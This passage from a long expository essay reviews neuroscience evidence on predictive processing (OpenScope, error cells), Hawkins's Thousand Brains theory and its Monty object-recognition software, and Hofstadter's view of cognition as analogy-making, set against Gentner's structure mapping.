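Much of this disagreement persists because laboratories use different animals, tasks and kinds of surprise. The Allen Institute in Seattle runs OpenScope, a programme in which outside scientists propose experiments and the institute's staff carry them out. Many proposals concerned prediction, so the organisers combined them into one experiment. The Transmitter's *A community-designed experiment tests open questions in predictive processing* describes how more than 50 scientists first wrote a review of the field in a shared document that attracted over 1,900 comments. That review is *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, by Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues.

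The project tests whether the cortex has one mechanism for all prediction errors or a different mechanism for each kind. Mice watch a stripe pattern that unexpectedly turns, stops or disappears, and the same events are repeated in different situations. The mouse's expectation comes from repetition in one situation, from its own running in another, and from a learned sequence of four patterns in another. The unexpected events occur about once every 11 seconds. If the same cells respond in the same way whatever the source of the expectation, a single mechanism becomes more likely.

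Researchers can also test for predictions about timing by occasionally making a pattern last longer or shorter than usual. The other patterns either all last the same time or vary widely in duration. If the brain's response signals a timing error, it should be larger when the usual duration is constant. The Allen Institute's *OpenScope's Predictive Processing Mesoscope Dataset* cites a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which the visual cortex's responses to unusual durations were about the same size in both conditions. Those responses may therefore reflect how neurons respond to any pattern, without any prediction about time.

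OpenScope has not yet answered its main question. Recording for the final dataset began in early 2026. By April, the electrical recordings that Peene (2025) posted in *Predictive Processing Community*, a public dataset, covered 14 mice, and the imaging that Peene (2026) posted covered six. The microscope with the finest detail can measure hundreds of synaptic inputs to a single neuron. The notes of a May 2026 meeting at the Allen Institute (2026) describe an analysis of such inputs to V1 in five mice. Inputs that responded strongly to the usual pattern also responded strongly to the unexpected one, and the analysis found no consistent effect of surprise. An apparent link between the activity before a pattern and the change the pattern caused came partly from how the researchers calculated the change.

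### Primed cells

Probes that record spikes can't detect Hawkins and Ahmad's primed cells, which are closer to firing but haven't fired. The probes can test whether more cells fire after a surprising input than after a correctly predicted one, as Hawkins and Ahmad predict.

The large study found no such increase in V1 for global oddballs, which counts against the model as a description of V1. But the model could still fit this result, because it can't rank the endings it has learned. After a few sequences ending in the rare pattern, it would predict both endings, so neither would be unexpected. This would explain the lack of an increase in V1, but if the animals' pupils kept reacting to the rare ending, some other part of the brain must have tracked how rare it was.

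*Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* describes visual neurons in mice that came to respond before particular images appeared, depending on where the animal was. This supports Hawkins's 2004 prediction that sensory regions contain cells that anticipate events. The response goes further than priming because it starts before the image appears.

Evidence from larger-scale signals is mixed. Körber (2026) analysed recordings from the surface of marmosets' brains and found information passing from prefrontal to temporal regions before each sound, but calls the evidence preliminary. Westerberg and his colleagues measured the electrical currents that synapses produce in mouse V1 and found no reliable difference before the last pattern. That result is little evidence about primed cells, because the mice expected one pattern in the main test and another in the comparison. If each expectation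 primed a similar number of cells, the average current could be the same.

Measuring the voltage of individual cells would be much more informative. It could also distinguish Hawkins's model from predictive routing, a theory that Bastos and his colleagues now prefer to predictive coding. In predictive routing, higher regions use slow brain rhythms to inhibit the cells that respond to an expected input, and a surprise produces more activity because it reaches uninhibited cells. Both theories imply less firing for an expected input, and neither needs dedicated error cells. But before the input arrives, the cells that respond to it should be closer to firing in Hawkins's model and further from firing in predictive routing. According to the Allen Institute's *Meeting Notes* (2026), OpenScope plans to image voltage below the firing point, which could provide this test.

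### Error cells

The best evidence for error cells comes from Keller's experiments on running mice. Some cells in the layers where Rao and Ballard expected to find error cells respond in proportion to the difference between predicted and actual speed. However, *Dendritic predictive coding* (2022) shows how a cell that represents the scene could produce a similar response if its dendrites made the comparison. The recordings are therefore stronger evidence that the cortex compares movement with sight than that a separate class of cells signals the result.

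Keller's group has begun to test the circuit. Vasilevskaya and Keller (2026), in *A Functional Influence Based Circuit Motif*, examined how the supposed error cells in layers 2 and 3 influence cells in layer 5 that may hold the brain's estimate of the scene. According to the eLife assessment, the results fit neither the hierarchical nor the non-hierarchical version of predictive processing. This is a more serious problem for the standard wiring diagram than another disputed oddball response would be, because it comes from a group that has long defended error cells.

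Outside the treadmill experiments, the evidence for errors about what comes next is weaker. In the large mouse study, only 5% of the probable pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 responded to global oddballs, a slightly smaller share than among all the neurons. In *Spatial predictive coding in visual cortical neurons*, Zhang, Grødem and colleagues (2025) recorded from thousands of neurons in mouse visual cortex and found that mismatch responses depended on whether an image was new to the mouse, not on whether it was unexpected at that moment. This finding and Heilbron and de Lange's results from photographs fit Rao and Ballard's original model, which predicts one part of a picture from the rest. They give less support to Hawkins's sequence memory, which predicts only what comes next.

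## The Thousand Brains theory and the Monty system

Hawkins and Ahmad's sequence memory can learn a melody as a fixed order of notes, but it can't predict what a moving finger will feel next. In *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?* (2017), Hawkins describes running his hand along a lectern. The order of the sensations depends on the path his hand takes, which can change each time. Only the features' positions on the lectern stay the same. Hawkins concluded that a column receiving input from a fingertip must also compute the fingertip's location on the object. It can then store features at locations in the object's reference frame.

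Hawkins saw a clue in layer 4. He says feedforward input accounts for only about 10% of the synapses on layer 4 cells. About half come from layer 6a, the upper part of layer 6, which also receives axons from layer 4. He proposed that layer 6a supplies the location.

### A fingertip on a mug

Suppose someone learns the shape of a new mug by touching it with one finger. When the fingertip meets the rim, layer 4 of its column represents a curved edge, and layer 6a represents the fingertip's location on the mug. Synapses between the active cells in the two layers strengthen, which binds the edge to that location. As the finger slides towards the handle, a movement signal reaches layer 6a and updates the location, much as a sailor works out a ship's position from its speed and heading. Neuroscientists call this updating path integration. The column then binds the next feature to the new location,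 and so on around the mug. Throughout, one group of layer 3 cells stays active and represents the mug as a whole.

The next time the person touches the mug, the column can predict what the finger will feel. Layer 6a shifts to represent the location where the finger will land, and its signals prime the layer 4 cells for the feature learned at that location. The priming works as it does in Hawkins and Ahmad's model neuron, except that the context is a location instead of the preceding notes. A column can therefore learn an object much larger than the patch of skin it serves, and predict features along a path the finger has never taken.

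One finger usually needs several touches to identify an object, but a whole hand may need only one grasp. Hawkins attributes this to voting, in which columns narrow down their candidates through long-range connections between layer 3 cells. A thumb on a curved wall might be touching a mug or a soup can, and a finger in a loop might be touching a mug or a pair of scissors. Only the mug fits both, so the columns for the thumb and finger both settle on it. Each column has its own model of the mug, and the theory takes its name from these many models.

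Columns can also vote across the senses. This would explain why axons run directly between the primary regions for sight, touch and hearing. Those connections would be useful if the regions represented objects, because the sight of a mug goes with the feel of it. They would be of little use if the regions represented only edges and tones, because a particular edge seldom goes with a particular tone.

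### A tilted head and a printed logo

Early versions of the theory left much of the cortex's long-range wiring unexplained. Hawkins and colleagues tried to explain it in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, posted in July 2025 and revised in August 2026. They start with the problem of orientation. If a reader tilts their head by 20 degrees, the letters fall on the retina at an angle, and the eyes have to move diagonally relative to the head to follow the line. Reading is still easy, so some part of the brain must turn both the letters and the movements back to the orientation in which the column learned them.

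Hawkins and colleagues think the thalamus does this. In their account, layer 6b, the lower part of layer 6, holds an estimate of how the object is turned relative to the sensor and sends it to relay cells in the thalamus. Each relay cell receives input from several cells in the retina but passes on only one at a time, and the signal from layer 6b determines which. A vertical line might excite three retinal cells. When the head tilts, the line excites a different three, and the relay cells switch inputs so that the cortex receives the same pattern as before. The thalamus also corrects incoming signals about movement in this way. Motor commands leaving the cortex need the opposite correction, which layer 5 would provide because these commands go to the motor centres without passing through the thalamus.

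The other addition concerns objects made of objects, such as a cup with a logo printed on it. Suppose one column in a lower region and one in a higher region both receive input from the same point on the cup. The lower column recognises the logo and the higher one recognises the cup. Layer 3 of the lower column sends the logo's identity up to layer 4 of the higher column, which binds it to the current location on the cup. Layer 6a of the higher column sends back the predicted location on the logo. The same feedback axon also spreads out in layer 1 and biases neighbouring columns towards predicting the logo, without specifying where on it they are.

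The two columns learn this relation one location at a time. This lets them represent a logo that bends halfway along or gets larger towards one end, which the simpler method of storing a single position, angle and size for the logo could not do. People learn such oddities in a few glances because they only have to learn new links between the logo and the cup, not either object again. The column also has to store the logo's angle and size relative to the cup. Hawkins and colleagues believe the thalamus calculates these too, but they have no detailed mechanism for the angle and call their idea about size a best guess.

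### How far this departs from the 2004 theory

In *On Intelligence* (2004), the lowest region handled small, fast-changing pieces, and only the higher regions had stable representations of whole melodies or objects. In the new theory, a column in V1 can learn a whole cup. Objects also aren't tied to particular levels. A lower region can represent a dog's head while a higher region represents the dog, and a moment later the higher region can represent the head while the lower one represents an eye. Two regions can work through many levels by shifting attention, whereas the 2004 hierarchy needed a region for each level. This is why Hawkins now describes the cortex as a heterarchy.

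Hawkins has kept the single algorithm, the names that pass upward and the predictions that pass downward. He has largely replaced order in time with location in space, and he has reversed his view of what the lowest regions can represent. Evidence for the old hierarchy therefore doesn't also support the new theory. The 2004 book would lead one to expect cells that respond to edges in V1 and to faces in higher regions, but Hawkins now has to explain why so few experimenters have found cells in V1 that represent whole objects.

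### Looking for reference frames in the brain

Hawkins and colleagues answer that few experimenters have looked in the right way, because they would need to present a V1 column with a familiar object small enough for it to explore. They also cite studies that identified complex objects from the combined activity of many cells in early sensory regions, but most researchers attribute such results to feedback from higher regions. Border ownership cells in V1 and V2 are better evidence for Hawkins. They respond to an edge only when it belongs to an object on a particular side, and they do so too quickly for feedback to be the whole explanation, though this response requires much less than a model of a whole object such as a cup.

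The theory's most specific claim is that layer 6 contains something like grid cells. Grid cells, which neuroscientists first found in the entorhinal cortex beside the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves. Together they represent its position, update it by path integration and form a new map in a new place. Hawkins thinks the neocortex is more likely to have adapted this complicated mechanism for objects than to have evolved another.

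Researchers have reported grid-like activity in several parts of the neocortex, including sensory cortex. Hawkins and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Long and Zhang, who found it in the touch region of rats. But those cells tracked the rat's position in its enclosure, while the theory requires cells that track the position of a paw or whisker on an object. Yu and colleagues came closer in 2025, when they found that the human parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the head, showed a grid-like response to the positions of coloured circles within a larger object. However, the parietal cortex is not a primary sensory region, and the study could not show which layer produced the response. Hawkins and colleagues accept that there is "no conclusive evidence" for object-centred reference frames in every column, or for grid cells in layer 6 that provide them.

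They add that finding no grid cells would not refute the main theory, because the cortex might build reference frames some other way. They also list reasons why an experiment might miss the cells. The animal has to be awake and exploring a familiar object, the cells lie deep in the cortex, and grid cells that map three dimensions may not show a regular grid. These difficulties are real, but they mean that a failed search would be very weak evidence against the theory.

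The thalamic proposal is easier to test. It implies that some V1 cells which prefer edges at a certain angle should keep responding to the same edge of a familiar object as it turns, even though the edge's angle on the retina changes. With plain stripes and no object, the same cells should respond according to the angle on the retina. A 1999 study by Sauvan and Peterhans found V1 cells in monkeys whose preferred angle stayed the same when the animal was tilted, but tilting also changes signals from the balance organs, which could make the correction without any model of an object. Franken and Reynolds's 2021 work on border ownership used squares, which look the same after a quarter-turn. The theory also requires a switch that lets one input drive a relay cell while blocking the others. A 2015 study found that relay cells in mice do receive several retinal inputs, but Hawkins and colleagues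 admit that neurons don't normally switch between inputs like this.

Two further predictions concern the cup and its logo. First, when someone attends to the logo, the lower region should represent the logo while the region above represents the cup. Second, the feedback synapses in layer 6 should exist only between columns that receive input from the same place. Hawkins and colleagues believe nobody has yet demonstrated either.

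### How Monty recognises a mug

Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the software that implements the theory. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) sets out its design. Sensor modules turn raw input into messages, learning modules play the part of columns, and a motor system moves the sensors. They all exchange messages in one format, so a builder can combine them freely. Many parts are deliberately not modelled on biology. Monty has no simulated neurons or grid cells, and it stores objects as points in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates.

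Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, give the mathematics and the first measurements. At each step, a sensor module looks at a small patch of surface and reports three things: its location b, the orientation S of the surface there, and other features n, such as colour. S comes from the direction the surface faces and the directions in which it curves. A learning module stores an object m as a set of such points in the object's own coordinates:

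model of m = {(xᵢ, Sᵢ, nᵢ)}

Storing a point takes a single step, with no gradual adjustment of weights. To recognise an object, the module keeps thousands of hypotheses, each of the form:

(m, R, x, e)

This means "the object is m, turned by rotation R, and the sensor is at location x on it", with evidence e. The module creates these hypotheses from its first observation. For every stored point, it works out how the object would have to be turned for that point to look like the patch in view:

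R = S Sᵢ⁻¹

Monty calculates an object's rotation from what it senses, so it can recognise the object at an angle it has never seen. A flat patch fits many rotations, so one stored point may produce several hypotheses.

The sensor then moves, and each hypothesis updates its location by path integration:

new x = old x + R⁻¹(new b − old b)

R⁻¹ undoes the supposed rotation of the object. Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that two hypotheses place the sensor at (2, 5) on a mug, in centimetres, and the sensor moves 3 cm to the right. If the mug has the same orientation as it did during learning, the new location is (5, 5). If someone has turned it a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the new location is (2, 2). If the model has a handle at one of these locations and bare wall at the other, the next observation will favour one hypothesis.

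To compare an observation with a hypothesis, the module finds the stored points near x and checks whether R⁻¹S matches their Sᵢ, and whether n matches their nᵢ:

change in e = (change from surface orientation) + (change from other features)

The first term can be positive or negative, but the second is never below zero. The wrong colour therefore adds less evidence for a mug than the right colour would but never subtracts any, while the wrong shape gradually rules the mug out. Monty answers when one hypothesis leads all the others by a fixed margin, or gives its best guess after a maximum number of steps, such as 500. If the evidence for several rotations of one object stays about equal for long enough, Monty reports that the object is symmetrical.

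Voting uses nearly the same formula as movement. Each module converts its own hypotheses into locations for another module's sensor, using the gap between the two sensors in place of a movement:

x for the receiver = x of the sender + R⁻¹(b of the receiver − b of the sender)

The receiving module raises the evidence for its hypotheses near these locations. Two modules that have each sensed part of a mug therefore support each other's hypotheses only if the parts fit together into one mug in one position.

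Monty can also choose where to look next. It takes the two most likely objects, turns and places both models as their hypotheses require, and finds the point on the leading object that is furthest from anything on its rival:

i* = the i that maximises minⱼ |pᵢ − qⱼ|

Here the pᵢ are the points of the leading object and the qⱼ are those of the rival. If the leading object is a mug and the rival is a soup can, the chosen point is on the mug's handle, and the sensor jumps there. Monty can compare two rotations of one object in the same way.

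Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles particle filtering, a method that robots use to work out where they are on a map. It also differs from the cortical theory in an important way, because Monty applies a different rotation for every hypothesis at once, whereas Hawkins's relay cells pass on one version of the input at a time. Monty's success therefore shows that reference frames are useful for recognising objects, but provides little evidence that columns have them or that the thalamus rotates its input.

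*Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) criticises Monty for discarding the order of its sensations, although the theory treats order as fundamental, and proposes a version that encodes order in the timing of spikes. For a rigid object such as a mug, ignoring order is mostly an advantage, because Monty can recognise the mug whatever path its sensor takes. The objection matters more for a melody, or for a stapler that opens and closes.

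### Seventy-seven household objects

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on the YCB set, 77 household objects that robotics researchers use as a standard. Monty learned each object from 14 angles, corresponding to the faces and corners of a cube. Its camera recorded the colour and depth of only a small patch at a time.

| Condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
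| Learned rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise included random errors in location with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. The last condition is the most informative, because many of the objects have similar shapes and a person might struggle to distinguish them without their colours and labels. Monty's evidence scores also grouped cutlery together and boxes together, and kept a yellow cup well apart from a mostly yellow sugar box. This fits Leadholm and colleagues' design, in which only surface orientation can count against a hypothesis.

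With a sensor that followed the surface like a finger, choosing where to look raised accuracy only from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps only from 30 to 28. Adding more learning modules made recognition much faster, with little change in accuracy. But some of the speedup may come from the stopping rule. Monty stopped as soon as two modules were confident, however many it had, and two out of sixteen will tend to become confident sooner than two out of two, even if the modules never vote.

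### The comparison with vision transformers

Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers, networks that apply the architecture of language models to images. They fixed Monty's camera at one point, so that neither system could look round the back of an object, and gave both the same views and labels. After one view of each object, Monty named about 50% of objects correctly and a transformer trained from scratch about 30%, compared with 1.3% for guessing. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. A transformer that had already trained on 14 million photographs learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but was much worse at judging their rotation. Monty's average rotation error after eight views was still 46 degrees, which suggests a minority of very large mistakes.

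In a test of continual learning, the systems were trained on the 77 objects one at a time and never returned to earlier ones. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly as the number of objects grew. The pretrained transformer forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones, because training on each object changed weights it needed to recognize the others. Monty also needed far less computation to learn, about 528 million times less if the transformer's pretraining is included.

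Some of the conditions were fair to the transformer. It received depth as well as colour, it saw the whole object at once, and Leadholm and colleagues tuned its training carefully. Others favoured Monty:

- The simulator gave Monty exact depth and exact sensor positions, from which it calculated the shape of the surface. The transformer had to learn what depth meant from a few hundred images, since its pretraining used only colour photographs. The comparison included no sensor noise.
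- Each object appeared alone. Monty therefore never had to decide where one object ended and another began, which is a large part of recognising things in a kitchen.
- Both systems learned from the true name and rotation of each object, but Monty used the rotation to join its views into one model. Without that label it would first have to work out how each new view fitted the old ones, and the study did not test this.
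- The transformer trained without altered copies of its images, a standard remedy when data is scarce.

The continual-learning result mostly reflects how the two systems store what they learn. Monty keeps a separate model for each object, so learning about a fork can't damage its model of a mug. An engineer could get much of the same protection by leaving a pretrained transformer unchanged, storing its output for every training view, and giving each new input the label of the closest stored output. Leadholm and colleagues point out that Monty used about 4 million stored numbers, against 86 million in the transformer, so its advantage did not come from greater capacity. But the computation Monty needs to recognize an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned, which would become a serious problem with many thousands of them.

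The figure of 528 million also counts the transformer's entire pretraining toward one small task, although the same pretrained network can be used for many others. The comparison with the transformer trained from scratch is a better guide, and there Monty still uses several orders of magnitude less computation.

A specialist method from robotics would have been a stronger comparison for judging rotation. On BOP, a benchmark for finding objects and their orientations in images, the leading entry scores about 0.92 out of 1 for average precision on YCB objects it did not train on. It uses depth as well as colour and takes about two minutes per image. The scores aren't comparable with Monty's, because these methods have to find objects in cluttered scenes and start with a three-dimensional model of each object, while Monty builds its own. But they do show that the transformer poorly represented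 what other approaches can do with depth.

The results are good evidence that storing shape in an object's own coordinates saves data and computation when the sensor provides reliable geometry. They don't yet show that Monty would keep this advantage in an ordinary room.

### From mugs to mugs with logos

The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/01* (2026), a recorded review of the previous year, lists the first time Monty moved a sensor in the real world, early work on objects that change their behaviour, and a dataset for testing objects made of other objects. The team had also improved how Monty recovers from a bad guess. It now samples new hypotheses for a few steps when the evidence for its best hypothesis stops growing, as *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026) describes. The project's *2026/04* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the team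 merged 197 sets of changes into the code, finished a research prototype of a sensor module for two-dimensional features, and built a prototype that runs Monty with a second simulator.

Progress on compositional learning has been slower. The test dataset uses common objects such as mugs with logos on them, including logos that bend, and Monty can first learn the parts separately. The Thousand Brains Project's *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects* says the team eventually wants Monty to discover parts without labels, such as the wing of a bird it has only seen whole. The team also plans scenes such as a dinner table, where the arrangement of plates and cutlery matters more than the style of the cutlery. In early 2026 it was still debugging the compositional models. Hawkins and colleagues wrote in that August's revision of their paper that their ideas about compositional learning had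 not yet been tested in computational models.

The Thousand Brains Project tested Monty on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and its *Evaluate on Omniglot Dataset* calls Monty's ability to generalise there "not great". Monty stores each character as one rigid shape, but two people can write the same letter with strokes of quite different lengths and angles. The team expects better results once one module learns the strokes and another learns how they fit together.

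Clay and colleagues also want Monty to learn categories, abstract concepts and language, and to model what people think. They expect the same reference frames to work for all of these, but the published tests cover only recognizing solid objects and their positions.

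## Hofstadter's claim that thinking is analogy-making

Monty has difficulty with handwriting because two people rarely form a letter in the same way. Hofstadter thinks that all recognition involves this difficulty and that people overcome it by making analogies. He argues for this in a 2001 essay, *Analogy as the Core of Cognition*, and at much greater length in *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), his book with Emmanuel Sander.

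### From a duck to an analogy

The essay starts from ordinary perception. A scene reaches the eye as millions of points of light and triggers a category the viewer already has, such as "duck" or "Victorian house". But a new duck differs from every earlier one, so the category can't fit it exactly. Hofstadter concludes that applying a category always means matching something new to something stored, despite many differences. He thinks it undeniable that this inexact matching is analogy-making.

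On this view, speakers choose words the same way, by matching the present situation to the kind of situation a word fits. This applies to "probably" as much as to "chair". Hofstadter noticed the process while watching the 1998 World Cup on Italian television. The commentators called some passes *suggerimenti*, "suggestions", but not others that looked much the same. They seemed to reserve the word for passes that created a chance to score. Hofstadter had no such category in English, so he had to work out consciously what the commentators judged without effort.

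The argument also covers being reminded of something, though here the stored item is a single event. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition counts the memory of one event as a concept, just like a blurred composite of a hundred similar events. In *Categories Are Connections*, Morville quotes Hofstadter and Sander's remark that it is "misleading to insist on a clear-cut distinction" between analogy-making and categorisation.

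### What "shadow" covers

Hofstadter calls a concept a package of analogies, and his main example is the word "shadow". In the basic case, an object blocks light. Mountains can block rain in a similar way, so people say the desert east of Oregon's Cascade range lies in a rain shadow. After a snowfall, the green patch under a tree could be called a snow shadow. A girl who joins her school swimming team may swim in the shadow of her mother, a former Olympic swimmer. A war casts a shadow on later generations, because the people it killed had no children or grandchildren.

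Hofstadter thinks that these uses share a core, but that people keep extending the concept by analogy, so there is no sharp line between the established uses and the new ones. "Rain shadow" is a standard phrase, "snow shadow" is less common, and the shadow in a population is probably new to most readers. The boundaries between concepts also vary from one language to another. English has separate words for "shadow" and "shade", which many languages don't, but it uses the single verb "know" where some languages have separate verbs for knowing facts and knowing people.

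These examples are good evidence that words gain new meanings through analogy, but weaker evidence about how speakers think when they use those words today. Someone can learn "rain shadow" in a geography lesson and use it correctly for years without comparing rain to light.

### Chunks and high-level perception

The mind can match whole situations to one another only if it treats each as a single item. Hofstadter explains this by chunking, the lifelong process of combining small concepts into larger ones. An experienced chess player sees a board as a few meaningful groups of pieces, while a beginner sees scattered pieces and soon forgets where they were.

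Hofstadter suspects that people remember nothing from infancy because a baby's concepts are too small to take in a whole event, as if the baby were looking at a room through a moving keyhole. He also uses chunking to explain why the years seem to speed up with age. Adults take in life in larger pieces, so each year contains fewer of them. He suggests, half-jokingly, that a person's *n*th year feels 1/*n* as long as the first, so the 70th would feel half as long as the 35th. He presents both explanations as hunches and gives no data for either.

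The newspaper story that made him think of "ethnic cleansing" involves a chunk of this size. The story activated many related concepts, which together called up another. Hofstadter calls this high-level perception. He admits that "perception" is an odd word for something that doesn't depend on any one sense, but he sees no clear boundary between this case and recognising a typeface as Art Deco.

### The pier at Frederikssund

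Hofstadter's most detailed example is a memory of his own. He and his friend Robert had agreed to meet one summer day in the Danish fishing village of Frederikssund, without setting a time or place. The obvious way to find each other was to walk around the streets, but Hofstadter spent an hour or two at the end of a very long pier, hoping Robert would spot him there.

About fifteen years later, he was trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word. After dozens of ordinary attempts such as "rendlook", he had the clever idea of starting with a silent *k*, as in "knee". Just as he realised that this probably wouldn't work either, he remembered the pier, which he hadn't thought of for years. In his analysis, the ordinary attempts correspond to walking around the village and the silent *k* to the pier. In both cases he had slowly lost hope in the more romantic plan.

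He builds a general account of thought on such episodes. A memory moves from long-term into short-term memory, where the person partly unpacks it. The pier memory might yield the drive from Stockholm, the exchange of letters or the growing disappointment, depending on what the person has recently been thinking about. Perceiving these contents in a new way triggers another memory, and the loop starts again.

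He illustrates the loop with a conversation, most of which took place. One speaker sees what look like emergency sirens attached to the cross on a church steeple and thinks of the phrase "Praise the Lord and pass the ammunition". The conversation moves to a hotel that stored luggage in its chapel, then to churches whose roofs have fallen in on worshippers. The other speaker thinks of the physicist Niels Bohr, who supposedly hung up a horseshoe because he had heard that it brought luck even to people who didn't believe in it. Hofstadter thinks everyday thought mostly wanders like this, and that problem-solving is a minor part of it.

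### Slips of the tongue as evidence

Hofstadter and Sander also draw on speech errors. Someone who means either "mop" or "broom" says "brop". Another speaker promises to "pull no stops unturned", combining "leave no stone unturned" and "pull out all the stops". Hofstadter takes such blends as signs that a situation calls up several stored phrases at once, which then compete.

The competing phrases can be very close in meaning. Hofstadter and Sander compare "spill the beans" with "let the cat out of the bag". A gang member who reveals a planned crime spills the beans, while a couple who tell friends about a pregnancy sooner than they intended let the cat out of the bag. Most native speakers never learned a rule for choosing between the two, and some would disagree about these cases, but usually only one phrase comes to mind.

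Standard models of word choice already predict occasional confusion between words for very similar concepts, as Alderete, Baese-Berk and colleagues (2023) explain in *A New Corpus of Lexical Substitution and Word Blend Errors*. They found such errors at a low but non-negligible rate in a large collection of spontaneous English speech. So the blends support Hofstadter's claim about competition, but they don't favour his theory over a simpler one in which similar words are linked in memory and the speaker sometimes picks the wrong one.

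Many other slips have little to do with concepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of saying "par cark" for "car park", and describes how experimenters induce such errors. Volunteers silently read pairs such as "dog bone", "dust ball" and "dead bug", then have to say "barn door" aloud quickly, and some say "darn bore" instead. The earlier pairs have prepared them for a *d* followed by a *b*, so the mistake can be explained without any resemblance between situations.

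Researchers have long had doubts about slips noted down in ordinary conversation, which is one reason they turned to experiments and recordings. Hofstadter himself says that often nobody present hears a blend, so a listener who collects them by ear will tend to notice the funny ones.

Remindings are open to the same bias. The pier makes a good story because it has so little in common with an anagram, whereas nobody would publish an account of one pier reminding them of another. *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) reviews experiments in which people mostly retrieved memories that resembled the present situation on the surface. Deeper structure mattered more once they had both cases in front of them. The pier example shows that deep remindings can happen, but they may be rare.

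*Surfaces and Essences* doesn't fill this gap. In his review, *Beneath the surface*, Ball (2013) found that the book gave a plausible account of how a child's idea of "mother" widens, but no evidence that children develop that way. He was more convinced by the chapter that traces Einstein's discoveries to analogies between areas of physics, though it contained almost none of Einstein's own words.

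### Gentner's structure mapping and its main rival

Most psychologists who study analogy mean something narrower by the word. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed the theory of structure mapping in 1983. In her theory, a person compares two descriptions, a familiar one called the base and a new one called the target, by pairing their parts under three rules:

- Each item in the base pairs with at most one item in the target.
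- If two statements pair up, the things they are about must pair up as well.
- A match between whole systems of connected relations is better than a match between scattered facts.

Once the parts are paired, the person can carry over whatever the base contains and the target lacks. Phineas, a program that used Gentner's theory, did this with a hot brick placed in cold water. It had no theory of heat, but it had a stored example in which a flow of liquid made two pressures equal. It paired those pressures with the temperatures of the brick and the water. Nothing in the new case corresponded to the flow, so the program proposed a new process that equalized the temperatures, then checked whether this would explain what happened to the brick.

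The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard developed a rival theory in which a good analogy satisfies several constraints at once: matching structure, similar meanings and the thinker's purpose. Their program, ACME, builds a network with a unit for every allowable pairing, and the units compete until the network settles.

Suppose one picture shows a robot repairing something and another shows a person repairing a robot. People match either the two robots or the two repairers, but they don't mix the two matches. Forbus and colleagues report that their own program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, finds both matches and usually prefers the one between the repairers, as people do. They say ACME produces a single mixture of the two.

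### Who boils the situation down?

Hofstadter thinks both programs start after the hard part, forming the descriptions, has been done. David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter argue in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (1992) that models which begin with hand-coded descriptions give a distorted picture of thought. They deny that perception can be separated from the rest of cognition even in principle, so they reject the defence that some other module could supply the descriptions ready-made.

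Hofstadter later made the point with an example that Holyoak and Thagard had used to explain ACME. The first two columns below give their descriptions of the events before the 1991 Gulf War and the Second World War, and Hofstadter added the third.

| Before the Gulf War | Before the Second World War | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| president-of (Saddam, Iraq) | führer-of (Hitler, Germany) | greater-than (5, 2) |
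| invade (Iraq, Kuwait) | occupy (Germany, Austria) | twice (2, 1) |

In every column, the second name in the top line is also the first name in the bottom line. That pattern is enough to pair Saddam with Hitler and Iraq with Germany, but also Saddam with the number 5 and Iraq with the number 2. ACME can also use information about which words have similar meanings. Hofstadter replied that if someone gave ACME the information that presidents are like conductors and invading is like marching onto something, it would find a strong analogy between the invasion of Kuwait and an orchestra walking on stage.

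He concluded that the insight was in choosing those two lines from everything people know about the wars, and that people had made that choice before the program ran. Each situation had become "a tiny, frozen caricature of itself", a phrase that Forbus and colleagues quote.

Forbus and colleagues answer that two processes can depend on each other and still be separate. The heart and lungs depend on each other, but physiologists have learned a great deal by studying them separately. Forbus and colleagues also deny that their descriptions contain only what the program needs. The brick example used 88 relations, compared with 15 in a typical problem for Hofstadter's program Copycat, and other programs had generated some of the descriptions.

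In one experiment, volunteers compared a drawing of an ambiguous creature with one of two others and listed what the pair had in common. Those given a three-pronged creature for comparison said that both had three prongs, and those given a four-pronged one said that both had four. The comparison had changed what they saw, as Hofstadter would expect. Forbus and colleagues accept this, but think that separate processes for describing and matching could produce the same result by taking turns. In their account, a rough first description allows a rough match, the match suggests what to look for, and a second look improves the description.

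This is a convincing answer to the claim that perception and analogy are inseparable in principle, but it is less convincing about the descriptions made by hand. Phineas could extend its knowledge of heat, but people had written the physical theories it started from and chosen the terms it used to describe pressures and flows. Forbus and colleagues also concede that some of their examples use words with little meaning behind them, as Hofstadter complained. How a mind reduces a war to a two-line description remained unexplained.

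### Does the definition exclude anything?

The most common objection to Hofstadter's thesis is that he defines "analogy" so broadly that the thesis can't be wrong. Ball asked whether extrapolating from the past, following a convention and making a Freudian slip all count as analogies, and whether any mental process could be made into an analogy by drawing an analogy. He found no way to test the idea. A reviewer of Hofstadter and Sander's book for the New York Journal of Books complained that the book offered "no theories, only examples", and thought its main claim might be a tautology.

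The objection is strongest against the step from inexact matching to analogy. No two coins are exactly alike, yet a vending machine accepts them by comparing their size and weight with stored values. By the essay's definition, the machine has matched something new to something stored that differs from it. If that counts as an analogy, then the claim that people think by analogy means only that they can classify things.

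Hofstadter offers a partial defence by comparing his essay to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which he says contributed to science mostly by suggesting a new way to look at familiar facts. He also grants that he may be claiming too much, which he thinks is common when good ideas are new. A new viewpoint can be useful without being testable, and his draws attention to questions that the structure-mapping programs left to their users, such as how people find the gist of a situation.

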